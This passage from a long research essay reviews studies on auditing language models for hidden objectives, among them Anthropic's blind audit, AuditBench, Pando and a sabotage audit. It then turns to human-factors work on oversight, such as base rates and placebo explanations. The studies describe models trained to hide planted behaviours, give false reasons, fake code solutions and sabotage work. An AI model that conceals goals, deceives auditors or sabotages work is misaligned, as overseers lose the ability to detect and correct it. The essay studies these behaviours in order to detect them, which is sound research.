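Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to a sample of the training data gave the correct explanation, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

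The successful teams all found the small set of training documents that described the 52 errors. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with worrying behaviour, looked through the SAE features that activated, and found one that was most active on documents about errors in reward models.

When Anthropic gave the same sentence to an ordinary search engine for similar text, it found the same documents as the SAE, because both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems misbehaving. The SAE did better on a harder version, in which the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching for similar text returned only other recipes, but the SAE features active at that moment included some about errors in reward models. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

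A comparison of four teams can't show how much any one tool helps. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. That team also had different members with different ideas, and the teams with the data chose their own combinations of chat, search and SAEs. The overall success rate is also very uncertain, since three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and says the work does not establish whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

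Adding a few more teams wouldn't solve the problem. Even if the panel raised an auditor's chance of success from 50% to 75%, a very large effect, the bank would need about 58 independent audits with the panel and 58 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The bank also couldn't reuse auditors on the same model, because they would know the answer after their first attempt.

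### AI agents in the auditor's place

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) therefore replaces the human auditor with an AI agent, a language model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own. Researchers can start the agent from the same state as often as they like, and it retains no memory of the answer from earlier runs.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The last of these is similar to a preference for one lender. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained each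 model not to admit the behaviour, again in two ways, which gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one of 12 additional tools. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and another language model marked the audit as successful if any guess was right. The investigator audited each model 16 times in each of 13 conditions, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

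With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many openings of ordinary text, and the model under investigation continued them outside the conversation format, where its training not to confess had less effect. The next two best tools also relied on a helper model to write varied prompts, and none of the three used information about the model's internals.

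Tools that used the model's internals did worse. SAE features helped little on average, although there were exceptions. On one model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits without the features and 8 of 16 with them, because they led it to ask about government policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 audits of that model.

To save money while developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested them without an investigation. In one test, Haiku 4.5 read a tool's output once and made ten guesses. In the other, a stronger model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the output was good evidence for it. Some tools that did well on these tests failed to help the agent in a full audit, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

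One explanation they give is that agents often ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the audits where the agent could have the model continue ordinary text without a helper, it never did. Another explanation is that some tools distracted the agent. One tool meant to make the model more honest instead led it to confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. With that tool, the success rate fell to 22.3%.

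The last explanation matters most for a display like the bank's panel. For the model that faked solutions, one SAE feature was about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the solutions were real. Recognising evidence for a known flaw is easier than thinking of the flaw, as the practitioners in Adebayo and colleagues' study also found. A short test in which the judge knows the answer therefore leaves out thinking of the flaw, the step where many audits fail.

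However, the poor results for SAEs apply to a particular tool. The agent received features from 50 standard prompts and couldn't see which features were active in its own conversations, whereas an auditor with the panel could. It also saw only the features' labels. In Anthropic's audit, the decisive clue was the training documents on which a feature was most active, and the labels alone might not have led anyone to them. The bank could easily test whether such documents help by adding passages from them to the panel.

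*AuditBench* also can't measure false alarms, since all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent knew there was something to find. In practice, an overseer can't submit ten guesses and let someone else pick the right one. A tool that produces many plausible suspicions would do well under this scoring but could make a bank hold back harmless models.

### Models that give false reasons

If an auditor can discover a flaw by asking the model, a study may credit an interpretability tool for a finding that good questioning alone would have produced. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a benchmark around this problem. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. They also trained some models to give their real reasons and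 others to give false reasons based on other facts, and did not train the rest to give reasons.

A language model then received ten cases with the trained model's decisions and, in most conditions, one tool's output for the same ten cases. It wrote down its guess at the rule, and a second language model used that guess to predict 90 more decisions. Every condition started from the same ten cases, so no tool could appear better just because it allowed more queries to the trained model.

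| Shown with the ten decisions | No training in giving reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

RelP measures how much each fact influences the decision. It is a refined version of the gradient, the method behind the simplest heatmaps. RelP helped whether or not the model gave honest reasons, but when the reasons were honest, asking the model for them worked slightly better. SAE features and circuit tracing, which produces graphs of influence, did not reliably help in any condition.

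Zhong and colleagues also examined why, and found that the strength of the SAE features did not distinguish the facts the rule used from those it ignored. The bank would have the same problem with the borrower who pastes a lender's leaflet into her question, because the "advertising copy" feature would be active whether or not it affected the recommendation.

They argue that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder, real audits. That doesn't quite follow, because the hidden rules depended on arbitrary thresholds, such as a risk score above 70, and SAE features may be better at showing that a model is representing a lender than at showing which threshold it applies. The task is also forward simulation, and the investigator couldn't choose its own questions. The results are still a good reason to give auditors without the panel the same opportunity to question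 the model as auditors with it.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

A planted flaw may be unusually easy to find. In Anthropic's audit, a small part of the training data explained everything that was wrong with the model, which Anthropic doesn't expect in real cases. Sheshadri and colleagues say that brief training on one behaviour changes only a small and fairly readable part of a model.

Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find, by damaging the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to Train Your Model Organism*, 2026) argue that researchers have mostly checked whether a model shows the planted behaviour, not whether it otherwise still resembles a normal model. The 80 *Pando* models they examined scored 86% as high as the original model on general conversation, and a language model could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's.

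Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a gentler training method. One of the nine tools they tested, the logit lens, tended to become more useful in the models whose general knowledge and conversational ability recovered most. The logit lens shows which words a model's activity points to before the model has finished computing its answer. Only one tool showed this pattern, so the damage doesn't explain all the poor results in *Pando*.

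They also built a set of medical models with planted biases, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. Whether a bias was more or less visible in higher-quality models depended on the bias. The racial bias was more visible in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, while a bias about women was less visible in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations among models that may differ in other ways, but they give researchers no simple way to correct for a badly planted flaw.

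The results of *AuditBench* also vary with how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded on 51% of audits with the easiest combination of training methods and 22% with the hardest, though the 14 behaviours were the same. That gap is larger than the improvement from the best tool. With the hardest combination, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. If a tool's usefulness changes this much between planted flaws, we can't assume it will carry over to natural ones.

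Researchers could get closer to natural flaws by using ones that people have already discovered. Sixt and colleagues mention that Twitter users found that the company's photo-cropping software favoured white people. An old model with a confirmed flaw like this has a known answer that nobody planted. The bank would need auditors who haven't heard about the flaw, and it could test them only on flaws that someone had noticed, probably from the model's outputs. But if the panel helped with planted objectives and not with these flaws, the bank would learn that its planted objectives might not be a good substitute for natural flaws.

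### From AI auditors to human ones

Bricken and colleagues gave their agent the same audit as Anthropic's four teams, with access to chat, the training data and interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It often failed because it became fixed on an early idea. When another agent combined the findings of many agents working in parallel, the success rate rose to 42%.

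All three human teams with access to the data succeeded. If each had a 13% chance, all three would succeed about once in 450 times, so a team of researchers was almost certainly better than a single agent. The comparison with 42% is much less clear, because all three would then succeed about 7% of the time. Bricken and colleagues had also developed their agents on this audit, which may have inflated the agents' scores.

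These figures compare success rates, but the question for the bank is whether the tools that help agents also help people. There is a little evidence that they do. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were crucial for their agents, and both had helped the human teams. But they warn that agents sometimes fail in ways people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, which limits any conclusion about which tools would help human auditors.

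For a more recent audit, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent based on Petri, a program that tests models in simulated situations, produced about 2,100 transcripts, which it scored and summarised. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, then had two hours to examine the results.

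Bowman classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by guessing. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had detected sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was hard to find among thousands of other transcripts, many of which showed milder problems. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

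In *AuditBench*, transcripts from Petri lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 30.9% because the agent followed their suggestions too closely. The two studies used different models and asked different questions, and Treutlein and colleagues had one expert auditor and saboteurs that made no attempt to hide. But a developer who had dropped Petri because an agent used it badly would have removed a tool that Bowman needed. People are more likely to share some of the agents' other failures. A busy auditor may also ignore a tool, or see a suggestive feature and not think of the right explanation.

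The bank could find out by having people audit some of the models that agents have already audited. An auditor can't repeat an audit, but she can work on a different model each day, with the panel on half the days and without it on the rest. Six auditors who each examined 20 models would produce 120 verdicts, about as many as the bank needs to detect a large effect. The bank could then compare how much the panel helps people with how much it helps agents on the same models. It should also include some untouched models. The auditors would gradually learn what planted flaws tend to look like, though, so their later verdicts might reflect skill at recognising tampering more than skill at judging an ordinary model.

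## Must the participants, stakes and error rates be real?

Having six professionals audit 20 models each would be expensive, and if half of those models had planted objectives, the auditors would see far more flaws than they do at work. The bank could save money by testing volunteers instead, or plant objectives in fewer models to bring the study closer to real audits. Either change might alter the result. Researchers can make the participants, the stakes or the error rate real without changing the other two, though people tend to call a whole study realistic or artificial.

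### Experts and crowd workers

Expertise made little difference in the studies of image networks by Borowski and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, but their tasks gave participants a set question and nearly all the information needed to answer it.

Suppose the panel shows that "reassurance" becomes more active whenever a borrower asks about repaying early. A volunteer can see this in the bars as well as an auditor can. But the auditor knows that lenders lose interest payments when people repay early, so she wonders whether the model is discouraging borrowers from doing so. The bank can use volunteers to test whether people notice the change, but to test whether people would find it suspicious, it would first have to teach the volunteers what auditors know.

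*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that only 12 of the 41 papers reviewed tested a system with the domain experts it was meant for. Many studies instead had crowd workers make decisions they would never face, such as whom a college should admit.

Ziadeh and Knoche think this helps explain why studies disagree about automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI system's recommendation over one's own judgement. They counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training, such as medical students, but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling articles by topic. In three more, experts did a task from their own job, and the evidence for automation bias was much weaker.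 (These add up to ten, not nine.) All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on their own kind of task.

The pattern is suggestive, but the experts also had more at stake than the crowd workers and used different systems. In most of the studies that found automation bias, participants made predictions about the future, which people find harder than judging the present. The survey therefore can't show how much expertise matters by itself. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend repeating existing studies with a different group of participants, which would be a much better test. They also point out that participants accepted systems most in studies with very realistic tasks. However, acceptance is a poor sign of good oversight, since it is also high when an overseer approves everything.

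Volunteers can score lower than experts and still be good stand-ins, as long as changing the display affects both groups' scores by the same amount. If bars raise volunteers' scores from 62 to 70% and auditors' scores from 77 to 85%, the bank could learn as much about the bars by testing only volunteers. But expertise can also change how much a display helps. Ziadeh and Knoche report that domain experts rely less on explanations of single outputs because they can often judge a case from the raw data. If an auditor can already see from the answer that a recommendation is bad, the panel doesn't help her, even if it helps a volunteer a great deal.

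### First use and practised use

Short studies test only people who are new to a display, although an overseer who uses it for a year is a beginner for just the first few days. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a new layout for reasoning traces, the written steps by which a language model reaches an answer. Participants practised on one example and then checked four answers, so the results cover only first-time use of the layout.

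Practice can change which display is better. Suppose auditors on their first day need four minutes per answer with a feature list and nine with a graph of influence. After a month they need two and a half minutes with the list and two with the graph. In a one-hour study, auditors would be faster with the list, although they would be faster with the graph for almost all of their careers. Researchers can check for this by plotting performance session by session. If people are still improving in the last session, the study hasn't measured how well they perform once they are practised.

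Researchers can also train people until they reach a set standard. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked people without medical training to look for cancers in breast x-rays. They chose cancers that were easy to recognise and repeated the training until each participant could point them out, so anyone who later missed a cancer probably did so for some reason other than not knowing what one looked like. The bank could train volunteers in the same way to recognise a few suspicious patterns on the panel, but they would still not recognise patterns they hadn't been taught.

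More practice doesn't always improve oversight. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study found their work repetitive, and the fraud analysts may have learnt to ignore unhelpful explanations. Both problems take time to develop, so researchers would miss them if they stopped as soon as participants had mastered the display.

### One fault in two cases, or one in a hundred

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the standard laboratory search, in which half the trials contain a target, with breast screening in North America, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. In many studies of AI oversight, participants also see about as many faulty cases as sound ones, because researchers learn little about missed faults from cases without faults.

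The base rate, meaning the share of cases that contain the fault, strongly affects how much an alarm means. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 answers are faulty, she raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so an alarm is right 89% of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 are faulty, she raises 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and an alarm is right about 7% of the time. In general, with base rate *p*,

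share of alarms that are right = *p* × hits ÷ [*p* × hits + (1 − *p*) × false alarms].

The base rate can also change which display is better. The table compares two invented displays for deciding whether to release a loan model. As before, the bank loses 100 points for releasing a faulty model and 20 for holding back any model.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models held back | 80% | 60% |
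| Sound models held back | 10% | 2% |
| Average loss per model if 50% are faulty | 19.0 | 26.2 |
| Average loss per model if 1% are faulty | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Display A is better when half the models are faulty, but display B is better when only 1% are. At 1%, the bank would lose only 1 point per model by releasing every model without an audit, so auditors with display A would do more harm than good. Researchers can calculate this from a balanced study without new participants if they report hits and false alarms separately. But the calculation assumes that people catch the same share of faults when faults are rare as when they are common.

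### Missing what is rare

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that this assumption is often false. People looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. According to Kunar and colleagues, they missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

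The effect also occurs with more lifelike images. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which volunteers searched x-rays of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000. Some misses may be slips by people who press the key too soon after answering "no" many times, but the effect persisted in later luggage experiments that let people correct their last answer.

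Trained professionals miss rare targets too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested screeners on five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many threats. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. So if the bank trains auditors on models half of which are faulty and tests them straight afterwards, they may be more alert during the test than they will be a month later.

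In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast x-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study.

| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
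|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. In a population where 1% have cancer, about 3% of alarms would be right at the laboratory's error rates, and almost the same percentage at the clinic's. But a prediction based on the laboratory's rates would have been 12 missed cancers in every 100, and the radiologists missed 30 in every 100 in the clinic.

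Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the base rate. They think an ideal comparison is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and reading thousands of healthy cases in a laboratory would take too long.

The usual explanation is that people become less willing to say yes and give up searching sooner, while their sensitivity (*d*′) stays the same. Evans and colleagues' rates give a *d*′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may also have distinguished cancers less well in the clinic, though the false alarm rates are too uncertain to be sure. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attributed the misses to lapses of attention instead.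 If they are right, a ten-minute study could use a realistic base rate and still find too few misses, because people's minds have had little time to wander.

Saying yes less often isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who wants the best expected score should raise an alarm only if the evidence is at least

β = [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

times as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one. At the bank, a false alarm costs 20 points, and a miss costs 80 more than holding the model back would have. The auditor should therefore require β = 0.25 if half the models are faulty, but about 25 if 1% are. She ought to miss more faults at 1%, and researchers can say that she misses too many only if they have stated the payoffs.

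Adding more people may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from students who classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous images on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because the vote is wrong whenever most of the voters are. However, Kunar and colleagues mention experiments in which having two people search the same display reduced the effect. If a case counts as suspicious when either of two people flags it, and their errors are independent, a 51% miss rate falls to 26%, but false alarms increase.

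A particular fault can also be rare even if faults in general are common. In a game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Rare items may also be less familiar or harder to see, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. An auditor who often catches models flattering borrowers may similarly miss the rare one that steers borrowers to a lender.

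### Error rates in studies of AI oversight

Schröppel's experiment has a typical balanced design. Each of 80 people checked four answers to mathematical word problems, two correct and two incorrect, and saw either the new layout or an ordinary reasoning trace. On the full set of 1,319 problems, the model was right about 95% of the time with either layout. Someone who approved every answer would therefore score 50% in the experiment but about 95% in ordinary use.

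People rated the new layout as significantly more useful and easier to use. They judged 62% of answers correctly with it and 68% with the ordinary trace, but the difference was not significant. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new layout recognised even one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with the ordinary trace. Combined with the accuracy figures, this implies that people caught roughly 24 to 35% of wrong answers with the new layout and 36 to 56% with the ordinary one. The groups are small and this gap may be due to chance, but for oversight the gap in errors caught is more worrying than the six-point difference in accuracy.

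Schröppel could not have learnt much from four answers per person at the natural error rate, since about four in five participants would have seen no mistakes. The balanced design was reasonable for comparing the layouts, but it can't show how many mistakes people would catch if 19 answers in 20 were right. They might catch even fewer than they did in the study.

Professionals checking AI output don't necessarily do better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. That experiment doesn't show how the error rate affected the physicians' performance. Amarasinghe and colleagues lowered the fraud rate from 50% to 15%, but they changed several other things too, so their results don't isolate its effect either. *Counting the Bandages* (2026)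 describes an experiment that lets researchers set the error rate in financial summaries, but the reviewer is an AI model, and the paper warns that the test doesn't directly apply to people.

In its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, the UK's AI Security Institute expects human auditors to see a stream of AI actions that is "nearly all fine", which makes it hard to stay attentive, and calls for research on how to measure and reduce the resulting biases. The low-prevalence effect probably carries over to checking a stream of short answers, which is much like screening luggage. It is less clear whether the effect applies to someone who spends a whole day auditing one model, but even then the evidence may be in a few transcripts among thousands, as it was for Bowman.

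### Pay and accountability

If volunteers receive 5 cents an answer whether they are right or wrong, someone who guesses every 10 seconds earns $18 an hour, while someone who studies the panel for a minute before each answer earns $3. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the automation bias in crowd-worker studies comes from such haste. Paying only for correct answers removes the reward for random guessing, but if only 1% of cases are faulty, a volunteer can still earn 99% of the maximum by calling every case sound.

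Researchers who ask for probabilities can use a proper scoring rule, which gives people the highest expected payment for reporting what they actually believe. One example pays

1 − (*r* − *o*)²,

where *r* is the reported probability of a fault and *o* is 1 if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects 0.91 if she says so, 0.90 if she says zero and 0.75 if she says 50%.

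Such a rule rewards honest reports but may give people little reason to examine the cases. If half the cases are faulty, someone who never looks and always reports 50% earns 0.75, and perfect knowledge would earn her another 0.25. If 1% are faulty, she earns 0.99 by always reporting 1%, and perfect knowledge would add only 0.01. When faults are rare, researchers therefore have to raise the rewards considerably to make looking worthwhile. The bus experiment that Wu and colleagues reanalysed had the same weakness.

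Schröppel paid a bonus to the best 25% of participants. This encourages effort, but it isn't a proper scoring rule, because someone who expects to finish just outside the top quarter may do better by gambling. Bonuses can also tempt people working at home to look for answers elsewhere. Schröppel excluded 36 of the original 122 participants because they copied text from the problems or answers at least twice, despite a warning meant to stop them using outside tools. There is no evidence that the bonus caused the copying, but a study of unaided oversight has to guard against the use of outside tools.

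Stakes affect searches for rare targets. Kunar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were rewarded for correct answers and penalised for misses showed a smaller low-prevalence effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets carried higher rewards than common ones. But when one target carried a higher reward and another appeared more often, frequency had the stronger influence.

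Kunar and colleagues tested ways to motivate people without money, with 20 people in each condition. In one experiment, 4% of the x-rays showed cancer, and some participants read false feedback saying that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. These participants missed fewer cancers than people without feedback but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell x-rays with cancer from those without did not significantly change. In another experiment, stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do one's best, a mild form of accountability, helped people search for letters but not for cancers.

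None of these people would have been held responsible for a missed cancer. But the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study thought they were judging real patients, and they still missed more cancers than they did in the laboratory, where cancer was more common. Real stakes therefore don't stop people from missing more when faults are rare, and a study that pays well but includes too many faults could still make a bank's auditors look much better than they are.

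### Choosing what to keep and what to vary

Which conditions the bank has to keep realistic depends on what it wants to know.

| Question | Participants | Stakes | Share of faulty cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read the panel? | Volunteers | Pay for correct answers | Half |
| Does the panel help auditors recognise suspicious behaviour? | Auditors | Stated payoffs | Half, with hits and false alarms reported separately |
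| How many faults will auditors miss in routine checks? | Practised auditors | Their normal responsibilities | Close to the real share |

The last row requires many answers. To show each auditor 20 faulty ones at a base rate of 1%, the bank needs 2,000. It could instead use 200 answers at a rate of 10%, which was low enough for students in Epping and colleagues' study to miss half of the cancerous cells. It could also follow Evans and colleagues and slip a few known faults into the auditors' ordinary work, which keeps the stakes and the surroundings real as well.

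If the bank doesn't know whether a condition matters, it can vary that condition and hold the others fixed. Epping and colleagues did this on a crowdsourcing platform for medical images. In every condition, cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that workers had to classify. Workers also received feedback on additional images, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous. They missed fewer cancerous cells when the share was 50%. The experiment also varied whether workers answered yes or no or gave a probability, so it tested both changes and their combinations. The bank could provide similar feedback by mixing known cases into its auditors' work and telling them afterwards what they had missed. It would have to watch for false alarms, because *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier remedy, which used bursts of frequent targets with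 feedback, increased them.

To test whether the base rate changes the panel's value, the bank could randomly assign people to work with or without the panel, at a base rate of 50% or 10%. Suppose the panel raises the share of faults caught from 70% to 85% at the higher rate, but only from 50% to 53% at the lower one. The benefit is then 12 percentage points smaller at the lower rate. With equal groups and similar variation in each, the bank would need about four times as many people to measure this difference as precisely as the panel's average benefit. It could recruit volunteers to reach that number, then have a few auditors repeat the low-rate condition.

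Nobody knows how often models have hidden objectives, so the bank can't copy the real rate in its test, but it can test at two quite different rates. The uncertainty matters less if the panel is worth buying at both. If it is worth buying only when half the models are faulty, the bank would need good reason to think that so many of them are.

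## Can a difference in performance be credited to the display?

Auditors with the panel may do better for reasons unrelated to the features it shows. They may spend longer on each answer because there is more on the screen, or try harder because they have a new tool. In both short perceptual tasks and day-long audits, researchers can address this problem by comparing the panel's users with people who differ from them in one known respect, and by randomly assigning the panel to people or tasks.

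### What the comparison group sees

Comparing people who have a tool with people who don't shows whether the tool as a whole helps, but not which part of it helps. In Buçinca and colleagues' study of meals, for example, people did 28 points better with a recommendation and an explanation than with no help, but only 6 points better than with the recommendation alone.

At the bank, auditors without the panel should still be able to question the model and should see as many answers as auditors with the panel, just as every investigator in *Pando* started from the same ten cases.

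Even then, having something extra to look at might improve performance by itself. To rule this out, researchers can give another group a placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no information about the model. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes such placebos as relatively underused in research on explaining AI. The bank could draw the panel's labels and bar lengths at random. A panel borrowed from another answer by the same model wouldn't work as a placebo, because it would still contain evidence about the model's objective.

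The bank could also give one group the same ten labels in a plain list, with their strengths as numbers. If the panel's users do no better than this group, the features may still be useful, but the bank has no evidence that the bars are. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Quality Without Usefulness*, with two language models in place of human readers. The models judged how far off forecasts of household electricity use were. They were right 41.7% of the time with figures on the forecast and the forecasting model, and 39.2% when they also had a readable summary of those figures. The difference was not significant, and people might benefit more from a summary than language models do.

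Comparing two complete products is less informative, because they usually differ in several ways. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that teaches beginners about language models. Users can read a model's internal activity as words with the logit lens, and copy activity from one prompt's run into another's to see whether the output changes. The researchers compared the tool with Transformer Explainer, which is also interactive, so that interactivity alone couldn't explain a difference.

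The 32 people with PatchLens answered 7.4 of 13 questions correctly on average, and the 29 with Transformer Explainer answered 8.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 questions in Transformer Explainer's favour to 0.3 in PatchLens's favour. The tools also covered different material. One question depended on the term "weights", which the PatchLens lessons don't use, and that question accounted for a quarter of the difference in average scores. The study had no group without a tool, so it can't show how much people learned from either one.

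### A placebo that beat a real explanation

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran a placebo experiment with 796 Mechanical Turk workers. In each of ten trials, workers saw explanations of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings, and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in practice. The researchers tested both models on New York listings but had trained one on Los Angeles listings, which made it less accurate.

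Each explanation was a bar chart of the inputs that mattered most to a prediction. Some workers saw charts for ridge or lasso regression, two simple models that add up weighted inputs. Others saw SHAP values, and a placebo group saw bars of random length. All the charts had the same style, so workers couldn't tell from the design which kind they had.

| Correct choices | 19 inputs | 27 inputs |
|---|---|---|
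| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 inputs, workers who saw SHAP values did almost 20 points better than guessing, but only 9 points better than workers who saw random bars. Workers who saw random bars also did better than those who saw charts for ridge or lasso regression. Dinu and colleagues suggest that workers who had no other basis for choosing picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown, although the instructions told them not to. That strategy would be right in five of the ten trials with 19 inputs and six of the ten with 27, which is very close to the scores of workers who saw random bars. They say another experiment would be needed to confirm this.

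Giving all the charts the same style removed one difference between the groups. But the ridge and lasso charts explained different models from the SHAP charts, so differences in performance between those groups can't be credited to the method of explanation alone.

A placebo can also harm performance, although random highlighting helped in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the hotel reviews. When Colin and colleagues gave some workers heatmaps that carried no information about the classifier, those workers predicted its output less well than workers without heatmaps. If the bank compared the panel only with a placebo that misled people, it might therefore mistake a useless panel for a helpful one. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* recommends including a group without explanations and, in studies that compare explanations, another group with a baseline such as random explanations.

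### An ideal explanation

If the panel doesn't help, the bank will want to know whether a better one could. Researchers can investigate this with an ideal explanation, designed to reveal the right answer. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) included one in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, a study of heatmaps with 43 people who had some machine learning experience.

Participants did two tasks. In model selection, they mostly judged which of two image classifiers was more likely to be right about a photograph. Both classifiers were supposed to detect trains and buses, but the researchers had trained one to detect cars, vans and trucks. In counterfactual simulation, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a classifier's output.

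The ideal heatmaps followed simple rules. In model selection, for example, they highlighted a vehicle if the photograph contained any vehicle and the classifier had detected a train or bus. If the classifier hadn't detected a train or bus, they highlighted some other object. Anyone who worked out the rules could tell from the highlighting which classifier was right. The table gives the scores of people who could see the heatmaps while answering.

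| | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| GradCAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Ideal heatmap | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of these heatmaps made a significant difference on either task after correction for multiple comparisons. Some participants with ideal heatmaps evidently never worked out the rules. In model selection, people who had seen SmoothGrad heatmaps on the practice examples but not while answering scored highest, at 80%, though their lead over people with ideal heatmaps could easily be due to chance.

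However, the study is too small to show that the ideal heatmaps were useless. It had only about six people in each of seven groups, and its published margins of error are consistent with a gain from ideal heatmaps in model selection of anywhere from about −5 to 21 points.

Im and colleagues also report that explanations helped people describe the models, but in only one of their comparisons. Five of the 12 people with ideal heatmaps mentioned that one classifier reacted to cars or other vehicles, compared with one of the six without heatmaps. If the heatmaps had no effect, a gap at least this large favouring the heatmap group would occur by chance about 31% of the time.

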